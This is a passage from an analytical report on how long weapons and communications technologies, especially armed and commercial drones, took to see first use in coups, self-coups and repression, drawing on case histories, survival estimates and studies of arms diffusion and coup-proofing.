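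The reason the attack failed is less clear. The interior minister said that signal jammers had disoriented one drone and that the other had gone out of control. An anti-government Twitter account, Soldados de Franelas, said that snipers had shot both down, but Bellingcat found no evidence for this. The account did not claim responsibility for the attack.

Venezuela's government detained six people within a day of the failed drone attack aimed at Maduro, and blamed opposition factions working with plotters in Miami and Bogotá. Officials gave no specific evidence, according to MPR News' *Venezuela detains 6 in failed drone attack aimed at Maduro* (2018). The authorities later arrested a general, a colonel and an opposition lawmaker, Juan Requesens, whom a court sentenced to eight years in prison. In 2019 a man who said he had helped organise the attack told reporters that the group was made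 up of army deserters. Nobody has independently confirmed either version.

### Baghdad, November 2021

The attack on Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, followed an October 2021 election in which parties tied to Iranian-backed militias lost many seats. Their supporters protested outside the government quarter, and security forces killed at least one protester. Qais al-Khazali, who led one of the militias, then threatened Kadhimi personally.

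Early on 7 November, attackers used small quadcopters to strike Kadhimi's house. Washington Institute's *Muqawama Meltdown, Part 2* reports that two hit the building, but The News International's *Drone attack on residence* reports that attackers launched three from near a bridge over the Tigris and that the defenders intercepted two. One unexploded munition was left on the roof. Kadhimi was unhurt, but the attack reportedly wounded six guards, according to USIP's *Role of Iran Proxies in Kadhimi Attack*.

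Nobody claimed the attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, the American commander in the region, blamed groups linked to Iran. The militias' media suggested that Kadhimi's own staff or Western spies had faked it. The physical evidence counts against the militias, because the unexploded munition closely matched one that a similar drone had carried in Baghdad in July 2020. The Washington Institute concludes that the same operators were probably behind both, along with several other flights against the militias' opponents. Kadhimi said he knew who was responsible and would expose them (DW, *Iraqi prime minister survives assassination attempt*, 2021), but his government never publicly proved who had ordered the attack.

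### Coup attempts or assassination attempts?

Iraq's president, Barham Saleh, called the Baghdad attack an attempted "coup against the Constitutional system". The term fits that attack better than the one in Caracas, because a coup attempt needs perpetrators from inside the state. The main suspects in Baghdad belonged to militias that Iraq had made part of its armed forces and was paying. The Caracas attackers may have been deserters, who had left the state, although a serving general, if involved, would have been an insider.

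Nobody seems to have been trying to take power in either case, although killing a ruler does remove him. No troops moved towards a ministry or a television station, and no one announced a new government. Kadhimi was a caretaker, and parliament would choose his successor. The Soufan Center's *Iraq Prime Minister Survives Election-Related Attack* (2021) interprets the attack as a warning to include pro-Iranian groups in the next cabinet. By contrast, the Moroccan airmen who fired on their king's plane in 1972 were serving officers, and they apparently had a defence minister ready to take over.

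This report therefore counts both attacks as assassination attempts, not coup attempts, though the Baghdad attack may have been meant only to frighten its target. The lag depends considerably on this classification and on which technology is chosen. In 2010, the French company Parrot began selling a drone that people could fly with a phone, so that year is a reasonable starting date for commercial drones.

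| First use in a coup attempt | Years since 2001 (military drones) | Years since 2010 (commercial drones) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caracas, 2018 | 17 | 8 |
| Baghdad, 2021 | 20 | 11 |
| No case by late 2026 | At least 25 | At least 16 |

If either attack did count, the lag from 2010 would be the fairer one, because the attackers used commercial drones and had no Predators.

### How governments have used drones

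Some cases of irregular retention are better candidates. In May 2023 the Libyan government in Tripoli struck targets around the town of Zawiya with armed drones. Its prime minister, Abdul Hamid Dbeibah, had stayed in office after the elections planned for December 2021 were not held. The government said it was attacking smugglers, but one strike hit the house of a member of parliament from the rival camp, and opponents accused Dbeibah of using the campaign against his enemies. If they were right, the lag for large military drones is 22 years.

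In Somalia, President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud signed constitutional amendments in March 2026 that lengthened the presidential term from four years to five. The speaker of parliament said the change applied to the current president, whose mandate would otherwise have ended on 15 May, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The opposition objected strongly. On the night of 3 September, an air strike hit a house in the border town of Doolow where an opposition general, Mahad Abdirahman Adan, was staying. Officials of Jubaland, the surrounding region, said the strike wounded five people, including the general and his wife, according to Kaab TV's *More Details Emerge on Alleged Turkish Airstrike Targeting Gen. Shub in Doolow* (2026).

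Garowe Online's *The Doolow Strike* (2026) links the attack to Turkish-operated drones that support the federal government. Jubaland blamed the Turkish and federal governments, neither of which has said who carried it out. In WardheerNews' *General Shub Breaks His Silence on Doolow Attack* (2026), the general says he saw an F-16, so the weapon may not have been a drone. He was an ally of a deposed regional president whose fighters were battling government-backed troops in Baidoa, which makes the strike hard to separate from civil war.

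Governments have also used drones against protesters, but mostly to watch them. In November 2025, a Bangladeshi tribunal convicted Sheikh Hasina in her absence and found that she had ordered the use of drones, helicopters and lethal weapons against the crowds of July 2024. She denies the charges. The drones seem to have located protesters for others to shoot. The army had put its first armed TB2s into service seven months before the protests, but there appear to be no reports that it used them against the protesters. In June 2026, observers spotted Albania's TB2s in an area where people were protesting against a luxury resort, according to Drone Wars UK.

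A few forces have dropped tear gas from drones, including Israeli troops at the Gaza border fence in 2018 and police in the Indian state of Haryana, who were trying to stop farmers marching on Delhi in February 2024. Neither government was in danger of falling, so these cases don't count as irregular retention. There seems to be no well-documented case of a government firing on a crowd of unarmed protesters from a large military drone.

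South Korean prosecutors have also accused Yoon Suk Yeol of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, which he declared two months later. The drones were unarmed and carried leaflets, but if the accusation is true, they were part of the preparation for a self-coup.

### Coups in countries that had armed drones

No confirmed case has been found of soldiers using armed drones to carry out a coup attempt. Sources said that Russian drones struck mutineers in Niger in August 2026, which would be the first use of armed drones against a coup attempt if the mutiny was one. The lag is exactly 25 years if Niger counts and at least 25 years if it does not. Because the evidence is so uncertain, this report treats armed drones as right-censored at 25 years, meaning that the lag is recorded only as at least that long.

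The delay is less impressive than it looks, because most coup-prone countries had no armed drones for the first twenty of those years. At least four coup attempts have taken place in countries that did have large armed drones.

| Attempt | First armed drones delivered | Months between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Türkiye, July 2016 | March 2016 | 4 |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | April 2022 | 5 |
| Niger, July 2023 | May 2022 | 14 |
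| Niger, August 2026 | May 2022 | 51 |

The Turkish army was still testing its TB2s when the coup attempt began. Niger was still training crews and building a base when its drones arrived, though it may have finished by July 2023. If plotters with access to drones used them one time in five, the chance of seeing no use in four attempts would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The lack of a case so far is therefore weak evidence that plotters have no use for drones.

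Plotters may already regard drones as a threat. The mutineers in Niger began by seizing the base that housed the drones. In January 2026 Burkina Faso's government said it had foiled a plot to kill its ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, and that the plotters had planned to disable the country's drone base. The government may have invented the plot, but a ruler's armed drones would clearly endanger any column of rebel vehicles.

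### The people behind a remote weapon

Armed drones are the closest precedent for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. A TB2 drone needs only about three people at its controls, and they can be far from the fighting. In 2026, Belgian crews in Belgium flew drones based in Sicily. Several coup-prone armies have also acquired large armed drones within a few years, though most of them have never had many combat aircraft.

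Distance may make an order to attack easier to obey. In 1991, Muscovites climbed onto Soviet tanks to argue with the crews, but protesters can't reach a drone crew in a locked room. A drone crew also can't defect by flying away in its aircraft, as the two Libyan colonels did in 2011. But drone operators may watch their targets for hours, which might make them less willing to fire, and they can still refuse. There are too few political cases to know which effect is stronger.

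Armed drones resemble autonomous weapons less when the people beyond the crew are counted. The US Air Force estimated in 2011 that keeping one Predator in the air around the clock took about 168 people, including mechanics and the analysts who study its video. A TB2 needs fewer, but it still needs a runway, people to load its weapons and a commander who will give the order. Using the invented 2% risk per person from the air raid example, a crew of three has a 94% chance of going undisturbed. If 25 ground staff also know about the plan, the chance falls to 57%.

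A ruler who does not trust his own drone crews can hire foreigners instead. Drone Wars UK thinks contractors probably fly the drones at an air base of the Libyan National Army, which controls eastern Libya. But a ruler who hires contractors depends on them, and often on a foreign government that can withhold spare parts and missiles.

If software replaced only the three people at the controls of a large drone, the drone would still need nearly all of its other personnel. Commercial drones already need very few people and no base, as the attacks in Caracas and Baghdad showed. But anyone who used one to kill a ruler would still need soldiers to take power, as plotters with combat aircraft did.

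## How long it took from fielding to first political use

Armed drones have gone 25 years without a confirmed political use, and television's first also took 25 years. The table below lists all seven technologies, with the worldwide lag in years in brackets after each case.

| Technology | Fielded | First use by plotters | First use by a ruler | First decisive use | Shortest lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
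| Broadcast radio | 1920 | Austria, 1934 (14) | Finland, 1932 (12) | Finland, 1932 (12) | 12 |
| Armoured vehicles | 1914 | Russia, 1917 (3) | Brazil, 1924 (10) | Greece, 1967 (53) | 3 |
| Combat aircraft | 1911 | Brazil, 1924 (13) | Brazil, 1924 (13) | Spain, 1936 (25) | 13 |
| Television | 1936 | Iraq, 1963 (27) | France, 1961 (25) | None agreed | 25 |
| Internet shutdowns | 1989 | Myanmar, 2021 (32) | Nepal, 2005 (16) | None found | 16 |
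| Face recognition | 1998 | None found (28+) | China, 2017 (19) | None found | 19 |
| Armed drones | 2001 | None confirmed (25+) | None confirmed (25+) | None confirmed | 25+ |

The shortest lags range from 3 years to at least 25, with a median of 16. The completed lags are upper limits. The German government's tanks and aircraft of early 1919 are left out because much of that fighting was civil war. In the Iraqi case, the officers who overthrew Abd al-Karim Qasim in February 1963 showed his corpse on television to convince his supporters that he was dead.

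Decisive uses are rarer and more open to dispute. Only radio, armour and aircraft have had one. Armour took 53 years from fielding to its first decisive use, but the tanks that plotters took from a Bangkok barracks in 1932 might count as decisive, which would cut the gap to 18 years.

Two rows depend on which technology is chosen. Replacing television with smartphones gives an interval of at most nine years, from the first iPhone in 2007 to the Turkish coup attempt of 2016. Replacing face recognition with internet monitoring also gives nine years, from the first public internet access in 1989 to Lin Hai's arrest in Shanghai in 1998. Making both changes lowers the median to 12 years.

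### Telegraph, machine gun, tear gas and helicopter

Four more technologies enlarge the sample slightly. The electric telegraph is the hardest of the four to assign a starting date. *The Electric Telegraph*, a short history of cables, records a British line in commercial use by 1837. But Grace's Guide gives 1846 as the founding year of the Electric Telegraph Company, the first to serve the public. *De la télégraphie électrique mise au service du public*, a French book from the telegraph's early years, says the company bought inventors' patents until it had a monopoly across England.

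In April 1848 the British government used its powers over the company's lines to obstruct the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote. A National Archives file on that spring's unrest also records the government's use of the company. The lag would be two years if counted from 1846, or 11 if counted from 1837.

The takeover may not count as irregular retention. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told parliament that July that the company's founding act let him take over the telegraph by warrant, according to Hansard. He added that this was expensive because the government had to compensate the company. The Peel Web, a history site, says the Chartists did not use the telegraph anyway. It quotes the historian Mather, who thought the telegraph mattered because it gave ministers more control over how local magistrates put down disorder.

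This looks more like lawful policing. A better first case is the self-coup of 2 December 1851, when Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte dissolved the French parliament and his interior ministry telegraphed orders to the prefects. The lag is five years if counted from 1846. Within France, it is six years from the state's first electric line, or nine months from when the public could first send messages.

The other three are simpler, though their lags are probably too long.

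- **Machine gun.** The US Army accepted the hand-cranked Gatling gun in 1866. Gatlings saw use in Buenos Aires in July 1890, when rebel army units and civilians tried to overthrow President Miguel Juárez Celman. They lost the battle, but he resigned within days. The lag is 24 years.
- **Tear gas.** French troops used tear-gas grenades in 1914. On 23 October 1956 Hungary's security police threw tear gas at a crowd outside the radio building in Budapest, and then opened fire. The lag is 42 years. Many police forces had tear gas by the 1930s, so there are very likely earlier cases.
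- **Helicopter.** On 2 October 1968 a helicopter dropped flares over a student rally in Mexico City shortly before troops began shooting. That cuts the lag from 32 years, the figure based on Isabel Perón's arrest, to 24.

The ten completed lags from fielding to first political use range from 3 to 42 years, with a median of 17.5. Including armed drones as an eleventh case, with a lag of more than 25 years, raises the median to 19.

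### Counting technologies that nobody has used yet

One unfinished case among eleven makes little difference, but unfinished cases can matter a lot, as they do for plotters. Plotters have not yet been seen using face recognition or armed drones. Their five completed lags are 3, 13, 14, 27 and 32 years. The median of 14 is too low because it leaves out these two technologies, which plotters have been slow to take up. Entering the time elapsed so far, 25 years for drones and 28 for face recognition, would also be wrong, because it would treat both as first used this year.

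The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It takes the lags in order, calculates at each first use the fraction of technologies unused until then that stayed unused beyond that year, and multiplies the fractions together. It includes a technology that nobody has used yet up to its present age, then drops it.

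| Years since fielding | What happened | At risk | Fraction still unused | Running estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | First use of armoured vehicles | 7 | 6/7 | 86% |
| 13 | First use of aircraft | 6 | 5/6 | 71% |
| 14 | First use of radio | 5 | 4/5 | 57% |
| 25 | Drones drop out unused | 4 | – | 57% |
| 27 | First use of television | 3 | 2/3 | 38% |
| 28 | Face recognition drops out unused | 2 | – | 38% |
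| 32 | First use of an internet shutdown | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

By this estimate, the share of technologies that plotters would still not have used falls below 50% at 27 years after fielding. That median is almost twice the figure from completed cases alone. The same method gives a median of 16 years for rulers. Rulers were first to use radio, television, internet shutdowns and face recognition, and were later than plotters only with armour.

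The last line of the table shouldn't be taken literally. The estimate falls to zero because only one technology was left, and plotters happened to use it. With seven cases, the median could easily be off by ten years either way. The method also assumes that the two unfinished cases are otherwise like the rest, which is doubtful because both are recent and coup attempts have become rarer.

### Why some lags are short

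Much of the variation could come from opportunity. Nobody can use a tank in a coup in a country that has no tanks, or in one that has no coups. A simple model makes this explicit:

first uses per year = coup attempts per year × share in states that have the technology × share of those in which someone uses it

The average wait for a first political use is one divided by the yearly rate of such uses. Suppose there are five coup attempts a year, 20% of them are in countries with the technology, and someone uses it in half of those. The rate is 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year, so the average wait is two years. If only 2% of the attempts are in countries that have it, and someone uses it in a quarter of those, the rate is 0.025 a year and the average wait is 40 years. Most of the difference comes from the tenfold drop in the share of attempts in countries that have the technology, so the waits could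 differ this much even if the weapon were about equally powerful in both cases.

The lags vary a good deal by chance. If the average wait is 40 years, there is a 22% chance of a first use within ten years and a 14% chance of none within eighty. Lags of 3 and 42 years could therefore come from technologies with the same underlying rate, though I doubt they did.

Armoured cars fit the model well. Russia was among the first countries with large units of them, and its government fell twice within three years. Armed drones fit it least well. They had existed for 15 years by the time of the first known coup attempt in a country with large ones.

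About 19 coup attempts have taken place in the seven years since the start of 2020, at least three of them in countries with large armed drones. That is 0.43 opportunities a year to use the drones. If someone used them in one in five of these attempts, the formula gives an average wait from now on of about 12 years, or under five years if someone used them in half. Both waits should get shorter because more countries are buying drones.

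The model leaves out rulers who use a technology without facing a coup attempt. Self-coups add about two opportunities a year by Goldsmith's count, and crackdowns on protest add many more. A ruler also starts with lawful command of whatever the state owns, while plotters have to win over or capture the unit that has it. That probably explains part of the difference between 16 years and 27.

### How quickly states get new weapons

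The second factor in the formula, the share of attempts in states that have the technology, depends on how weapons spread. The best evidence comes from *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender 2025), which uses about 500 sources to record when countries adopted 29 arms technologies between 1816 and 2023, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone.

Weapons usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few states adopt a new weapon, most others follow quickly once it has proved effective, and some hold out. Prussia issued breech-loading rifles in 1848, and for years only a few of its allies copied it. Then Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 nearly every state had breech-loaders. Tanks, jets and modern artillery cost more, and some states still had none fifty years after the first country adopted them.

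Even the leading military powers (those in Western Europe, plus Russia and the United States) adopted new weapons an average of five to ten years after the first user, because different countries led at different times. Many other countries took decades.

Hariri and Wingender compared 1,064 pairs of countries and technologies to see which states adopted weapons sooner. Each figure is the number of years sooner that a state fitting the description adopted a weapon.

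| Characteristic of the state | Taken alone | With the other characteristics | Same country compared with itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At war within ten years of the weapon's introduction | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Neighbour adopted within those ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median military and industrial resources | 7.3 | 4.7 | No clear effect |
| Above-median income per head | 6.3 | 4.5 | No clear effect |
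| Democracy | 4.5 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The last column compares each country's record across different weapons, which removes the effects of the country's permanent characteristics. Wealth drops out of that column mainly because rich countries mostly stay rich, not because money is irrelevant. The comparison also leaves out states that never adopted a weapon, so it probably understates how far behind the slowest were.

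For coups, the effect of wealth matters most, because attempts happen mainly in poorer countries, which get new weapons late. The share of coup attempts that take place in countries with a given weapon will therefore usually be lower than the share of all countries that have it. War can close this gap quickly, as it did in Russia after 1914 and, with drones, in the Sahel after 2020.

If adoption follows an S-curve, a lack of early uses is also weak evidence about how often the weapon will be used later. Suppose there are again five coup attempts a year, and someone uses the weapon in a quarter of those where it is available. If 2% of attempts in the first 20 years, and 20% after that, are in countries that have the weapon, the expected number of uses is 0.5 in the first 20 years and 1.25 in the next five.

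The data record whether a state has a weapon, but not how many it has or which units hold them. Hariri and Wingender argue that armies tend to re-equip fast once they start. Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and had two million within five years. This tendency is weaker for expensive weapons.

### Disputed dates and missing cases

The starting dates are debatable. Hariri and Wingender count an early aircraft as an arms technology only if it carried mounted machine guns or was a heavy bomber, which excludes the planes whose crews threw bombs by hand in 1911. Counting from the purpose-built attack planes of the First World War would cut the lag for aircraft from 13 years to about nine.

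They also split tanks, fighters and attack helicopters into generations, and the lag could be measured separately for each one. Jet fighters entered service in 1944, and a loyal jet pilot shot down a rebel plane over Buenos Aires in June 1955, 11 years later. Fourth-generation jets date from 1972, 20 years before F-16s defended Venezuela's president in 1992. Neither lag is far from 13 years, which is mildly reassuring. But someone could make political use appear to be getting faster or slower by choosing which generations to count.

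Unrecorded uses make lags look too long, which is the opposite of the error from unfinished cases. If people used a technology politically every four years on average, and historians recorded half of those uses, the first recorded use would come after eight years on average. The error is probably largest for old technologies. In the 1920s no bystanders posted video of armoured cars and aircraft, and the only surviving record of a flight over a provincial garrison may be a regimental diary. Some of the apparent delay for radio and aircraft is therefore probably due to missing records.

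### Weapons chosen for another reason

The biggest problem is still that all seven technologies are on the list because they are famous for political use. Correcting for this requires a list compiled for another purpose. The 29 technologies in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* are unsuitable because Hariri and Wingender were studying repression and left out weapons that governments rarely use at home, such as ballistic missiles.

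Vaynman and Volpe (2023) listed 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms for *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control rather than coups. They aimed to include every kind that states have put into operational use since about 1760, and checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They excluded anything that can't itself be a weapon or carry one, such as the telegraph, so the list can correct the estimate for weapons but not for communications.

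Eight of the 24 technologies have no usable starting date. Artillery, explosives, firearms and warships are too old, and for biotechnology, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and railcars it is hard to say when the military version began. The table shows the other 16. It dates air defence from 1940 because Vaynman and Volpe trace its debut to Britain's combination of radar and fighters. The other dates don't come from their list.

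| Weapon | Fielded | Earliest political use found | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armoured vehicles | 1914 | Russia, 1917 | 3 |
| Hypersonic vehicles | 2019 | None | 7+ |
| Laser weapons | 2014 | None | 12+ |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 1911 | Brazil, 1924 | 13 |
| Air defence | 1940 | Argentina, 1955 | 15 |
| Machine guns | 1866 | Argentina, 1890 | 24 |
| Torpedoes | About 1870 | Brazil, 1894 | 24 |
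| Helicopters | 1944 | Mexico, 1968 | 24 |
| Armed drones | 2001 | None confirmed | 25+ |
| Submarines | 1900 | Spain, 1936 | 36 |
| Chemical weapons, including tear gas | 1914 | Hungary, 1956 | 42 |
| Airships | About 1907 | None before retirement in 1962 | 55+ |
| Military satellites | 1960 | None as a weapon | 66+ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | None | 81+ |
| Cruise missiles | 1944 | None | 82+ |
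| Long-range rockets | 1944 | None | 82+ |

Governments have used even torpedoes and submarines, which seem unlikely weapons in a coup, against attempts to overthrow them. In April 1894 a Brazilian government ship torpedoed the *Aquidabã*, the main battleship of a naval revolt that had begun as an attempt to force out President Floriano Peixoto. In July 1936 the Spanish Republic sent submarines to the Strait of Gibraltar to stop Franco's troops from crossing. Both cases took some effort to find, so "none" elsewhere in the table may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

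Nuclear weapons have not been used in a coup, though there have been opportunities. France had a nuclear device at its Saharan test site during the Algiers putsch of April 1961, and exploded it on the day the generals gave up, reportedly in part to keep it out of their hands. There were also coups in the Soviet Union in 1991 and Pakistan in 1999, both nuclear-armed by then. But a bomb that would destroy the capital is of no use to someone who wants to govern from it, so the last factor in the model is close to zero.

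The Kaplan–Meier estimate for these 16 weapons falls below half at 36 years:

15/16 × 12/13 × 11/12 × 8/11 × 6/7 ≈ 0.49

The fractions correspond to the first political uses at 3, 13, 15, 24 and 36 years after fielding. The estimate stays at about 41% after the chemical weapons entry at 42 years, because nobody has used any of the remaining five technologies politically.

The median lag for the 16 weapons is 36 years, more than double the 16 years for the seven famous technologies. Five of the seven (71%) had a political use within 20 years, compared with an estimated 21% of the 16 weapons. Selective memory could account for that whole gap. If a person making a list recalled every technology with a political use in its first 20 years, but only one in ten of the others, about 73% of the list would be quick cases.

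The correction may go too far. A list built for the study of arms control will favour weapons that states fear other states having, such as missiles and submarines, over the ordinary equipment of police and garrison troops. Leaving out motor vehicles probably lengthens the estimate too, since soldiers were driving lorries around Petrograd in 1917. If the four modern entries without a starting date each had a ten-year lag, the median would drop to 24 years. For a new weapon picked without regard to politics, 24 to 36 years seems a fairer central guess than 16, with a substantial chance that nobody ever uses it politically.

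## Whether new arms bring more coups or longer rule

The lags show when someone first used a weapon politically, but not whether governments fell more often afterwards or rulers stayed in power longer. A weapon can appear in many coups without making coups more common, as with tanks. It can also keep a ruler in office without being fired, if people stay at home because they know he has it. We therefore need separate evidence on whether a weapon was used, how often coups happened and how long rulers lasted.

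*Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender 2023) provides the broadest evidence on coups and length of rule. It covers all independent states from 1820 to 2010 and uses an earlier version of Hariri and Wingender's arms data to score each state by how many of 29 technologies it had adopted.

Many poor countries now have weapons far ahead of their economies. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, incomes per head in the poorest countries in 2010 were lower than in the richest countries in 1820. Yet those poor countries had, on average, adopted as many weapons technologies as the rich ones had in the 1960s. A modern assault rifle costs the American government only about 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century.

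### Better-armed autocracies democratize less

Autocracies with more advanced arms become democracies less often, but this could be because secure rulers buy more weapons. Weapons spread partly according to geography, which no single government controls, so Hariri and Wingender used each country's location to separate cause from effect.

The study predicts how well armed each country would be in each year from its location alone, using the technologies that other countries had adopted and giving nearer countries more weight. A country 500 kilometres away counts twice as much as one 1,000 kilometres away. The study then tests whether autocracies predicted to be well armed democratized less often.

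The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* finds that autocrats with the most advanced arsenals are about 1.3 percentage points less likely to lose power each year than those with the least advanced. Scientia gives the difference over ten years as 14 points, although 1.3 points a year adds up to at most 13.

Even a drop of 1.3 percentage points is large for such a rare event. Suppose an autocracy has a 5% chance of ending each year, so that it lasts 20 years on average. Cutting the chance to 3.7% raises the average to 27 years. But the estimate covers only democratization, and many autocrats lose power to another autocrat.

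Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis with the original data, which cover 169 countries. The main results held when they left out any single country, decade or world region, and when they gave older technologies less weight.

Sen and colleagues were less sure that location affects democracy only through weapons. Hariri and Wingender had found no link between their location measure and income, trade, wars or military disputes. Sen and colleagues compared the measure with 1,000 randomly shuffled versions of itself and found it related to all four. They warn that they simplified the test because rebuilding the measure for every shuffle would have taken about ten days of computing. Shuffling the finished values can also make chance associations look real if it scrambles the order of a country's years. The objection doesn't disprove Hariri and Wingender's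 argument, but countries with well-armed neighbours may well differ from others in ways that affect their politics.

Weapons can also delay democracy without repression. In Western Europe, rulers who needed mass armies had to raise taxes and conscript men, and they often granted political rights in return. Hariri and Wingender argue in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that tanks and aircraft made mass armies obsolete, so later rulers had less need to bargain. Their related study of 1850 to 2010 found that countries whose arms were far ahead of their economic development had less democracy, more violent repression and more corrupt bureaucracies.

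### What happens after an uprising begins

Popular uprisings contributed to about two-thirds of democratizations between 1820 and 2010, according to the University of Copenhagen, so it matters whether rulers can defeat them. In a 2025 draft introducing their updated data, Hariri and Wingender examined what happened after resistance movements began in autocracies between 1895 and 2019. For each year, they split the autocracies into a better-armed half and a less well-armed half, after adjusting for income per head, the year and each autocracy's lasting features.

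In the less well-armed half of countries, democratization was 15 percentage points more likely one year after resistance began than the year before it began, and the chance stayed higher for the next four years. In the better-armed half, the effect was small and statistically insignificant after one year, and close to zero after that. One sentence in the draft mistakenly attributes this second result to countries with "less advanced arms", but the accompanying graph shows that it applies to the better-armed half.

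These are correlations, and a ruler who buys better weapons may also be improving his police. But if a strong arsenal deters all but the most determined opponents, the movements that do start should be stronger than average, which makes their failure more striking. Other evidence links equipment to violence. *Does Police Militarization Increase Repression?* (Stavro and Welch, 2023) studied 102 countries from 1994 to 2010 and found more torture and extrajudicial killing where the police were more militarized.

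New technology doesn't help a ruler whose soldiers won't fight. Egypt's soldiers would not fight for Mubarak in 2011. Bashar al-Assad's forces used combat helicopters against protesters in Syria, and he survived that uprising. But he lost Damascus to rebels in December 2024, less than two weeks after they began their offensive, because much of his army had stopped fighting.

### Why coups are different

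Hariri and Wingender report that advanced arms reduce the likelihood of every kind of regime change "except military coups". They found no correlation between advanced arms and coups. They suggest that better arms make officers more able to seize power but less inclined to, which fits Huntington's advice to give soldiers "toys", meaning new military equipment.

There may be a simpler reason. A crowd doesn't have the ruler's weapons, but the two sides in a coup usually have the same ones. If one soldier can hold off *f* protesters, a ruler facing a crowd of *N* needs *N*/*f* loyal soldiers. With invented numbers, a crowd of 50,000 takes 5,000 soldiers to control if each can hold off ten people, but only 500 if each can hold off a hundred. In a coup, let *L* be the strength of the loyal troops and *R* that of the rebels. If a new weapon multiplies everyone's strength by *a*, the balance is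 unchanged:

*aL* / *aR* = *L* / *R*

Wars between states are a useful comparison because one side often does have better weapons. Hariri and Wingender studied 103 such wars between 1816 and 2007. The states that started them won 89% of the time when they had the more advanced arms and 50% when they had the less advanced ones, counting draws as half a win. Better-armed states also tend to be richer and more industrialized, which explains part of the difference, but it remained substantial after Hariri and Wingender controlled for each side's material resources.

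Better weapons also reduce the number of people a ruler depends on. For the same military spending, states with more advanced arms have smaller armies. A ruler then has fewer soldiers to keep loyal, but a plotter also has fewer to win over. These effects could roughly cancel out, which would fit the lack of a correlation between advanced arms and coups.

If arms protect rulers from crowds but not from officers, coups should cause a larger share of regime falls, even if they are no more frequent. Suppose an autocracy faces a 2% yearly risk of falling to a coup and a 3% risk of falling to an uprising. Coups would then cause 40% of falls. If better weapons cut the risk from uprisings to 1.7%, that share would rise to 54%.

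In reality the share has fallen sharply since 2000, so something other than weapons must have made coups rarer.

### Numbers of technologies and numbers of tanks

The mechanization study found fewer coup attempts in countries with more armoured vehicles per soldier. That result and the lack of a correlation here could both be right, because they are based on different measures.

Hariri and Wingender's count of technologies ignores quantity. A hypothetical army of 50,000 with 30 of the latest tanks, a few modern jets and some attack helicopters would therefore score higher than an army of the same size with 1,500 tanks from the 1950s and no aircraft. But the first would have only 0.06 armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers, while the second would have three. If coups become rarer because officers fear a battle between armoured units, the second army should have fewer coups. In the first, one regiment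 might hold all the tanks, as the plotters did around Athens in 1967, and have little to fear from the rest of the army.

The periods also differ, since the mechanization data begin in 1979 and *Jumping the Gun* goes back to 1820. New weapons might have helped plotters when few units had them and deterred plotters once most units did, so the average effect over both periods could be near zero. The outcomes differ as well, because the mechanization study includes failed attempts, while a coup presumably has to succeed to count as regime change. Counting only successful coups leaves fewer events and makes a modest effect harder to detect, so the lack of a correlation doesn't prove that arms have no effect on coups.

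*Arms Transfers and Coups d'État*, a study of 35 African countries, found that arms imports directly reduced the likelihood of coups in the long run, apparently because they gave officers what they wanted. But the imports also added to instability indirectly, by making the army stronger relative to civilian institutions. Because these effects work in opposite directions, a study that measured only the total effect might find very little.

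### Arming a rival force

A ruler can shift the balance between loyal and rebel troops by giving a new weapon to only one side. Suppose an army has eight battalions and the presidential guard has two. If only the guard gets a weapon that makes each of its battalions worth five ordinary ones, it has the strength of ten battalions against the army's eight.

Political scientists call this form of coup-proofing counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, who has studied it most closely, used data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years for her 2020 book. Her earlier article, *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), combined statistics with sixteen case studies and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers with rival forces.

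She attributes this mainly to soldiers having their own reasons to resist, and less to the difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces. In the earlier two-officer example, the reluctant officer joined the coup if he thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to join. If he expected the plotters to disband his unit, and so valued a successful coup at 0.2 instead of 1, he would need to be about 91% sure that the other would join.

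But rival forces don't seem to deter plotters. De Bruin found that counterbalancing is not associated with fewer coup attempts, according to a summary by Hamilton College, where she teaches. She told the college in an interview that it can provoke them. Regular officers resent the new force, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), and a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war when several forces are armed.

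Whether a ruler gains overall depends on the size of these effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of being overthrown is 2%. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30% and attempts stay as likely, his risk falls to 1.2%. But if resentment of the guard raises the chance of an attempt above 6.7%, his risk is higher than it was without the guard.

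A reviewer of De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, had found in his own research that counterbalancing did little to prevent coups, which is consistent with her results on coup attempts. He wanted to see how her results on whether coups succeed would change with other measures of rival forces.

A guard force that rivals the army can protect a ruler, as Benin's Republican Guard did in 2025, but it can also overthrow him, as Niger's presidential guard did in 2023. The better a ruler arms his guard, the less the rest of the army can do if the guard turns on him.

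### Did Cold War patrons supply the stability?

During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and France often gave friendly governments money, intelligence and advisers along with weapons, and sometimes sent troops to protect them. Well-armed rulers might therefore have lasted longer because of this support rather than their new weapons.

Using location to predict a country's arms doesn't remove this problem, because a patron's clients are often neighbours. The weapons of Poland and Hungary would help predict those of Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union was ready to use force to keep communist governments in power in all three.

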